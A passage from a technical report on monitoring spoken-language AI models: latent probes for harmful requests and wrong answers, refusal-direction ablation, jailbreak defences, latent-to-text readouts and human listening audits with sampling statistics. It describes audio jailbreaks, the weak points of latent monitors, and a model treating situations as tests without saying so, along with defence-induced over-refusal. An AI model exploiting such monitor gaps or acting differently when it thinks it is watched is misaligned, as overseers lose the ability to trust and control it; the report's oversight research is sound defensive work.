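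Even a perfect CKA score would not guarantee that a probe trained on text also works on speech. CKA stays the same if one set of latents is rotated relative to the other, but a probe measures latents along one fixed direction, *w*. If the speech latents were an exact copy of the text latents rotated by 90 degrees, CKA would be 1 and the probe could be useless. The only way to find out whether the probe works on speech is to test it on speech.

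He and colleagues did this for a probe that predicts whether the model will answer a question wrongly. They presented 600 questions as text and as synthetic speech, trained a probe on the text latents at each layer of MiniCPM-o 4.5, and ran it on the speech latents. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.54 to 0.60 in the first nine layers and 0.81 to 0.87 from layer 19 on, a little over halfway through the network. The best layers of MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Qwen2.5-Omni reached 0.80 and 0.83. The low AUC in the early layers fits the weak alignment that Kim and colleagues found at the input.

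*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) provides a second test, based on refusals. It found the direction in Qwen2.5-Omni's latents that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, once using typed requests and once using the same requests spoken by a synthetic voice. Removing the speech-derived direction from layer 16 while the model processed harmful speech made its first word much less likely to be the start of a refusal. Removing the text-derived direction instead had 99% as much effect.

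These results are encouraging for middle layers, but the speech was mostly synthetic and free of hesitation, noise and interruptions. Foo and Lee used a single voice reading the text word for word. He et al. report that their text-trained probe also worked on new recordings of human speakers. Anyone reusing a text-trained probe should still measure its detection and false-alarm rates on real calls, separately for each language.

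### How well probes detect harmful requests and wrong answers

In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the internal representations of LLaMA-Omni, an 8-billion-parameter model, to flag harmful spoken requests. Its accuracy averaged 93% over nine sets of recordings, ranging from 82% to 99%. On the six sets that also existed as text, it again averaged 93%, while Llama Guard 3, a text safety model given the exact words, averaged 85%.

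Those accuracies are hard to interpret because some of the sets, such as AdvBench, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The lowest score, 82%, was on a set of web comments, some of them harmless. The same method scored 93% on those comments as text. Verma and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate for speech. They also used the same speech synthesiser for the training recordings and several of the test sets, so the results on those sets don't show how well the classifier would work on new voices.

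False alarms have been a serious problem for text probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Such a prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. A threshold set on one dataset also did not work on another. However, the probes kept most of their ability to rank prompts after developers had turned the original model into a chat or reasoning model. A probe may therefore still be useful after a model is updated, but it should be tested again.

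Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) combine detection with a response in *AEGIS*. They tested six open audio models on jailbreaks, requests designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by hiding a harmful question in a conversation between several speakers. When a jailbreak worked, a probe on the middle layers could usually still distinguish the request from a harmless one, but the later layers showed almost no tendency to refuse.

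In AEGIS, a small network reads a middle layer and scores the risk. If the score is above a threshold, extra weights in the later layers push the model towards refusing. The share of unsafe answers, as judged by another model, fell from 17.9% to 0.4% on average. When the training data excluded the jailbreaks being tested, the average fell only to 2.6%. Voxtral Small did worse than average on two unfamiliar sets of jailbreaks, which still produced unsafe answers 10% and 13% of the time, down from 19% and 23%.

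AEGIS also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On spoken questions that only sound dangerous, the six models refused about 17% of the time without AEGIS and 23% with it. For Gemma 4 E4B, the rate almost doubled, from 11% to 21%. Liao and colleagues don't report the risk score's own false-alarm rate, but the score clearly helps limit these refusals. When they removed it from Qwen2-Audio and applied the extra weights to every request, refusals of harmless questions rose by 22 percentage points instead of 5.

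A defence based on Whisper transcripts cut Qwen2-Audio's unsafe answers to the jailbreaks with several speakers from 42% to 3%, but raised them from 17% to 31% on another set. AEGIS kept both rates below 1%. The test covered only one fairly old model and one simple use of transcripts, but it suggests that latents can help with attacks that survive transcription.

OMNIGUARD and AEGIS both monitor what the user says. The closest test of monitoring what the model says is a study of wrong answers, in which He and colleagues used a probe to read MiniCPM-o 4.5's latents just as it started to speak, and sent a stronger model the questions that MiniCPM-o seemed likely to get wrong. In a live comparison, 80.8% of answers were right with this probe, compared with 77.3% with a small text model that judged the risk of a wrong answer from a transcript of the question. The probe also saved 0.64 seconds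 on questions that both methods left to the voice model.

The text-trained probe reached an AUC of about 0.86 on speech, which would be too low for a monitor that interrupts people. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 44% of the wrong answers, and one with a 1% rate would catch 20%.

The probe also worked much better on some mistakes than on others. Its AUC was 0.81 for specific but false answers, which made up 70% of the failures, but only 0.47 for slips in multi-step reasoning. That is no better than guessing, perhaps because the slip happens after the probe has taken its reading. Waiting for two more chunks of the answer raised the average AUC on outside test sets from 0.76 to 0.79.

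He and colleagues graded the text of the answers, not the sound, so their result doesn't show that a probe could detect a voice saying "banana" where the text stream contains "apple". None of these tests measured that or looked for deception or other deliberate misbehaviour in speech. To build a probe for mismatches, a developer could use recordings in which a person has confirmed that the speech and text differ, and read the latents of the part of the model that chooses the audio tokens.

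### Turning latents into words

A probe detects only what its developer trained it to detect. A second approach translates the latents into words, which might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

One way to do this is the logit lens. A model normally turns only its last layer's activity into a probability for each token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) applied it to models with about 3 billion parameters whose training data mixed speech and text in the same sentences. In one of them, the most likely tokens were mostly sounds in the first few layers, mostly text through the middle of the network, and sounds again at the end. The words a person had just spoken often appeared among the text tokens, although nobody had trained the model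 to transcribe.

The researchers also used two other methods: finding the written words whose latents were most similar, and training a probe to name the word. For natural speech, this is how often each method recovered the word being spoken and the word that came next:

| Method | Word being spoken | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 72% | 27% |
| Similarity to written words | 40% | 20% |
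| Trained probe | 89% | 57% |

These words appeal to an overseer because they come from the same run that produced the reply. In the earlier example, the latents might show whether the model interpreted the patient's dose as fifteen or fifty milligrams, which neither a separate recogniser nor out-of-band transcription can establish.

But the percentages overstate how close the method comes to a transcript. A word counted as recovered if it was among the ten most likely candidates at any layer and any position within the word. If a word spans ten positions and the model has 28 layers, that allows 2,800 entries, many of them repeats. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an overseer trying to find out what the model heard would have to choose among the candidates.

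The latents also contain words that nobody has said. When a speaker said "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" appeared in the latents before anyone said it. If an overseer finds "fifty" in the latents, it might be what the model heard or a dose it predicted.

Some models' internal activity contains few readable words. With the logit lens, Sternberg and colleagues recovered about half or more of the spoken words in their better models, but under 6% in three versions trained without mixed speech and text. An empty readout doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) points out that what a speech model passes to its language model probably encodes more than the nearest text tokens reveal.

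Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first describes the latents *h* in writing, and the second tries to rebuild *h* from that description alone. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt version close to the original, so the description has to carry information about *h*. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and they confirmed such findings by other means.

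However, training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A false detail is barely penalized if it has little effect on how well the second copy can rebuild *h*. For a voice model, a description might read "a worried caller asks about taking fifty milligrams" and be right about the worry and the topic, which may account for much of *h*, but wrong about the number. Nothing in the wording marks the number as less certain. A reviewer should treat such a description as a reason to check the recording or run a separate test.

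Other readouts have been noisy too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read concepts from a text model's middle layers, which they present as an early result. The method works partly by discarding groups of latents that give poor readings and filtering out spurious words.

Anthropic has made monitoring its models' latents a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their text less useful for oversight. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read latents directly. He is writing about Anthropic's models in general, not about speech in particular.

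### Who can use these monitors

A developer can read the latents of its own model, and so can a company that runs an open model such as Moshi or MiniCPM-o on its own machines. Customers of a closed model receive audio, text and events from the service, but no latents. Verma and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, as do Liao and colleagues. An outside auditor usually has no more access than a customer, and can't solve the problem by probing an open model instead, because the probe's weights *w* fit only one particular network.

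Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That access could include latents, although the announcement doesn't mention them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood, so auditors would need more than access to judge how far to trust a monitor.

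An auditor who can't see the model's internal activity can still test a developer's claims about a monitor that reads it. The auditor could prepare recordings of harmless and harmful conversations in several voices and languages, keep the labels secret, and have the developer return the monitor's score for each recording. The auditor could then calculate detection and false-alarm rates from the scores and labels.

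## Checking a sample of recordings by ear

One automatic check can't show how many faults another has missed if both tend to miss the same ones. To find out, people have to listen to some of the recordings.

Listening to recordings can catch misreadings that don't appear in a speech recogniser's transcript. *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors* (Luo and Wan, 2026) tested a Chinese speech synthesiser on 110 news items that it seemed likely to misread. Some contained a sports score such as 13-11, which the synthesiser might read as a range. A reviewer listened to each item before looking at any recogniser's transcript, and heard a misreading in 55 of them. For 46 of the 55, at least one recogniser had written the correct form, so comparing its transcript with the original text could have missed the error.

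The choice of recogniser made a large difference. Of 97 hidden misreadings from two synthesisers, Qwen3-ASR wrote the correct form for 40 and Paraformer for only 2. Luo and Wan deliberately chose difficult items, so these figures are not rates for ordinary speech.

### How to run the audit

1. Save the audio that each user received, the output transcript, and a record of what the user's device played.
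2. Draw one sample at random from all replies and another from the replies that the automatic comparison flagged. Mix the two, so that listeners don't know which is which.
3. Have a listener play each recording without the transcript and write down the words, marking unclear ones instead of guessing.
4. Save that version so that nobody can change it, then show the transcript. The listener marks every difference and replays those parts.
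5. Grade each difference as minor, standard or serious, as captioners do.
6. Have a second person repeat steps 3 to 5 on part of both samples, without seeing the first person's answers. A third person settles disagreements.

*Beyond Aggregate WER* (Kellert, Harish and colleagues, 2026) gives useful rules for step 3, drawn from a study of online Spanish lessons. The transcribers wrote what they heard without correcting or translating it, kept false starts and repeated words, and put double parentheses around anything unintelligible. In an audit of a voice model, these rules would preserve a half-spoken medicine name that a transcriber might otherwise complete.

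For long replies, asking listeners about the important details, such as "What dose did the assistant give?", is quicker than having them write down every word. *SP-MCQA* (2025) tested synthetic speech this way, with multiple-choice questions. Two people answered each question, and a third joined if they disagreed. One task in ten had a known answer, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who got one of these wrong. An audit could screen its listeners in the same way, using recordings with known faults. Open questions are safer than multiple choice, though, because a list of answers can influence what listeners think they heard.

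The grading in step 5 depends on the purpose of the conversation. "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" may not matter in small talk but is serious in a booking. In *SITAR* (2026), two people sorted 120 transcript differences into three grades and agreed on 108. Seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a change in the information also changed the intended outcome. Graders therefore need to know what the user was trying to do. They should learn this only after they have written down what they heard, because background knowledge can change what people hear.

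### Why people should listen before they read

Reading a transcript first can make people hear words that nobody said. *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there* (Fraser, 2018) demonstrated this with one minute of an indistinct covert recording from a murder trial. Seventy-six native English speakers first wrote down what they could hear. One wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up because it vaguely fitted some of the syllables.

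Fraser then asked 37 of the participants to find that phrase in the recording. Twenty-five said they definitely heard it, and the other 12 thought they did. When 30 of them transcribed the recording again, 24 included the full phrase.

The other 39 participants looked for "At the start we made a pact", an inaccurate phrase from the police transcript that had helped to secure a conviction. None of the 76 had heard it without prompting, but 11 of the 39 now located it where the police had. It fitted the sound less well than the bank account phrase, which probably explains why fewer people accepted it. A recogniser's mistakes usually resemble the sound, so people checking its transcript may accept them more readily.

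A suggested phrase can also affect how people hear the rest of a recording. Of the people who transcribed the recording again after reading about the bank account, 37% wrote "bank" in a different part of it, up from 3% before.

A listener's confidence doesn't help identify these mistakes. In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021), the researchers played 50 students part of an emergency call that included a few seconds of heavy breathing. Nobody heard "I shot the prick" until the researchers suggested it. About half then accepted the phrase, and most of them were confident.

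The order of suggestions also mattered. "I can't breathe" is a more plausible interpretation of the same sound, and 84% accepted it when it was the first suggestion, but only 68% did after reading the false confession. A listener who has already read a wrong transcript may therefore be unable to hear the recording without being influenced by it.

One explanation is that matching text makes unclear speech seem clearer. *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* reports that people rated distorted speech as clearer the more closely the written words matched its sounds. A transcript with one wrong syllable could therefore still make a garbled word sound clearer than it is.

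These experiments all used poor or deliberately distorted audio. A voice model's output is usually much cleaner, so captions should have less influence on how an auditor hears most of its words. The effect is likely to be strongest where the voice garbles a word or the user has a bad phone line, which is also where an auditor most needs an independent opinion.

Evidence from more ordinary recordings is mixed. In *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026), five people corrected automatic transcripts of German survey interviews while listening to the audio. Some words appeared only in the original automatic transcript, and two of the five left in about twice as many of these as the others did, which suggests that they had accepted some of its mistakes. The researchers also found 55 stretches of speech missing from the corrected text, mostly short answers or remarks about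 the equipment.

Kellert and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion that starting from an automatic transcript had introduced no systematic differences. Their corrected transcripts agreed on 92% of words with ones that other people had made from the audio alone. But the comparison covered less than six minutes of audio, and the 8% of words that differed could include the rare faults that an audit is meant to find. Correcting an existing transcript may be good enough for estimating an average word error rate, but an audit should use step 3.

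### How reliable the listeners are

Careful listeners also make mistakes. Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues (2026) had people transcribe clips of American religious radio for *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*. When two people transcribed the same 100 clips, the word error rate (WER) between their transcripts was 2.57%. The WER between the recogniser's transcripts and a person's was 5.14% on the larger set of 599 clips.

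At that rate, two people transcribing a 100-word reply would differ on two or three words. Most of these differences are probably harmless, but they mean an auditor can't treat every difference between a listener's version and the output transcript as the model's error. The replay in step 4 removes many of the listener's mistakes.

Transcribers disagree more on harder recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites a 2017 study in which human transcribers had error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% on two sets of conversational speech. In *Specifying Challenges in Transcribing Covert Recordings* (2021), Love and Wright gave eight professional transcribers the same four-minute recording of five people in a busy restaurant. The transcribers often disagreed about what was said and who said it, and some left out speech that others included.

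Sometimes no listener can tell whether a transcript is correct. In *HALAS* (2026), a study of text that speech recognisers had invented, the person who checked the references marked 14% of the examples as inaudible. The study used recordings on which recognisers disagreed, so a random sample should contain a smaller share of inaudible ones. An audit needs an "unclear" category, and its report should include the number of recordings in that category.

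To measure agreement on a judgment such as "fault" or "no fault", researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Luo and Wan had someone who couldn't see the first labels relabel 30 of their recordings. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a recogniser had hidden a misreading in 27 of the 30 recordings, or 90%. Half of the original labels were "hidden", so chance agreement was 50%, and κ = (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

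How closely listeners agree depends on what they are asked. In *HALAS*, where people marked words with no basis in the sound, agreement (κ) was 0.87. *DEAF* (2026) asked listeners about properties of the sound itself, and κ for pairs of listeners ranged from 0.54 to 0.70. They agreed less about emotion when the words suggested a different feeling from the voice. An audit of tone therefore needs more listeners per recording than an audit of words.

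Reviewers can also have high overall agreement but disagree more often about the faults. Reviewers in *Neyshekar* (2026) checked recordings of people reading Persian sentences and rejected any with missing words, hesitations or other errors. Agreement was 92.4% overall, but 95.6% for accepted recordings and only 72.3% for rejected ones. Faults in a voice model may be much rarer, so an auditor should report agreement on the faulty recordings separately. Including the flagged sample in step 6 helps because a random sample may contain too few faults to measure this agreement.

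### What a sample can show

The following numbers are assumptions. Suppose a voice model gives 10,000 replies and 50 of them diverge from their transcripts. An automatic comparison catches 90% of the divergent replies and wrongly flags 8% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech diverges from transcript | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Speech matches transcript | 796 | 9,154 | 9,950 |
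| Total | 841 | 9,159 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 841 flags are correct, so people who listen to every flagged reply will hear about 18 good ones for each bad one. Adding recordings with known faults could help keep them attentive. They could find most of the 45, but they would not hear the five divergent replies that the comparison missed.

Finding missed problems requires checking a sample of unflagged replies. *TalkTag* (2026) took this approach to check a program that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech. Reviewers examined all 854 items in which the program had marked an error and a random sample of 2,200 in which it had changed nothing.

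If such a sample contains no divergence, the rule of three shows how common divergence could still be. Suppose a share *p* of replies diverge. The chance that *n* random replies include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 random replies contain no divergence, the upper limit on the divergence rate for the whole group is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies.

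Applied to the 9,159 unflagged replies, the rule gives these limits:

| Unflagged replies heard, none divergent | 95% upper limit | Divergent replies that could remain | Approximate listening time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 92 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 16 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 47 hours |

The exact limits are slightly lower because the group is finite. The listening times are based on the pace in a study by Züfle and colleagues, whose raters took an average of 56 minutes to judge 60 dialogues. Transcribing every word would take longer.

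A clean sample of 300 is therefore weak evidence that the automatic comparison misses almost nothing. In the example, the comparison missed only five faulty replies, and there is an 85% chance that a sample of 300 would include none of them. But a clean sample alone isn't enough to tell whether the comparison missed five or 80. An auditor who finds 45 real faults among the flagged replies and none in the sample should report the 45 and the possibility of about 92 more.

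The upper limit is higher if listeners miss some divergences. If they notice only 80%, the formula becomes 3/(0.8 × *n*), and a sample of 300 with no divergences found gives 1.25% instead of 1%. The rule of three no longer applies if listeners find even one divergence. With one in 300, the upper limit is about 1.6%.

The rule also assumes the replies are independent. If faults cluster in a few bad calls, 300 replies from 30 calls give much less information than 300 from 300 calls.

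The later parts of long conversations deserve extra samples. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, played recorded human speech to full-duplex models for up to an hour. In one conversation, a model was coherent at first, repeated itself after 6 minutes and spoke gibberish after 13. Moshi and a similar model, PersonaPlex, eventually produced gibberish in all of these tests unless the researchers changed how the models stored the conversation. An audit that draws mostly on short calls, or on the first few minutes of long ones, could miss these failures.

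Transcripts can also miss short user turns. In the German interviews, every recogniser missed at least 13% of the lines that contained a single word, often a "yes", a "no" or a number on a scale. When the user's answer authorises a payment or a booking, an auditor should listen to it even if the transcript seems complete. Auditors should report the results of these extra checks separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the overall rate.

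### Keeping the recordings

These checks require the audio. GPT-Live's stereo recordings let an auditor hear each speaker separately even when they talk over each other, but OpenAI turns storage off by default, and nobody can turn it on for a call that has already gone wrong. The recording is ready only after the session closes and the service finishes saving it. OpenAI keeps it for 30 days, so a monthly audit might miss the oldest calls.

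Some customers choose zero data retention for privacy. GPT-Live's storage is then unavailable, and their content is excluded from OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs. OpenAI says these customers are responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for meeting any legal duties on moderation and reporting. A developer with zero data retention who wants to check recordings by ear has to save the audio that its own application sends and receives.

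The model's channel may include speech that the user's device never played, such as the end of a warning that the user interrupted. For each reply, an auditor should therefore record whether the transcript matches the generated audio and how much of that audio was played. When an application connects to GPT-Live over WebSocket, the audio events contain no timing information, so the application has to keep its own record of what was played.

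Some products routinely delete audio once they have transcribed it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's record mode, which transcribes meetings and voice notes, does this automatically. Deletion protects the speakers' voices, but it also means that nobody can check a disputed sentence against the recording later.

Recordings also create risks for users. A voice can identify someone, and a call may reveal their health, their finances or another person in the room. Schrottenbacher and colleagues withheld their audio from other researchers to protect participants, and acknowledge that this prevents outsiders from testing new speech recognisers against the corrected transcripts. An overseer faces the same trade-off when deciding how long to keep calls and who may hear them.

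Legal limits on that decision vary by place. US federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents (18 U.S.C. § 2511). California requires consent from all parties to a confidential communication (Penal Code § 632). In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent. If a company relies on consent, the user must give it through a clear affirmative act, so playing "This call may be recorded" and continuing the call may not be enough. The regulation also requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete or anonymize it when they no longer need it.

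A company can get much of the evidence it needs without keeping every call for long. It could hold recordings for a few days, run the automatic comparison, draw both samples and delete the rest. If it wants only a random sample, it can choose the calls before they begin and record no others. To check the output transcript, it could keep only the model's channel, although the model may still repeat a name or a diagnosis.

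If the company records only people who agree, the results apply only to them. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, for example by talking about more sensitive subjects. The company can compare the two groups on things that don't require a recording, such as language and length of call, and report any large difference alongside the results.
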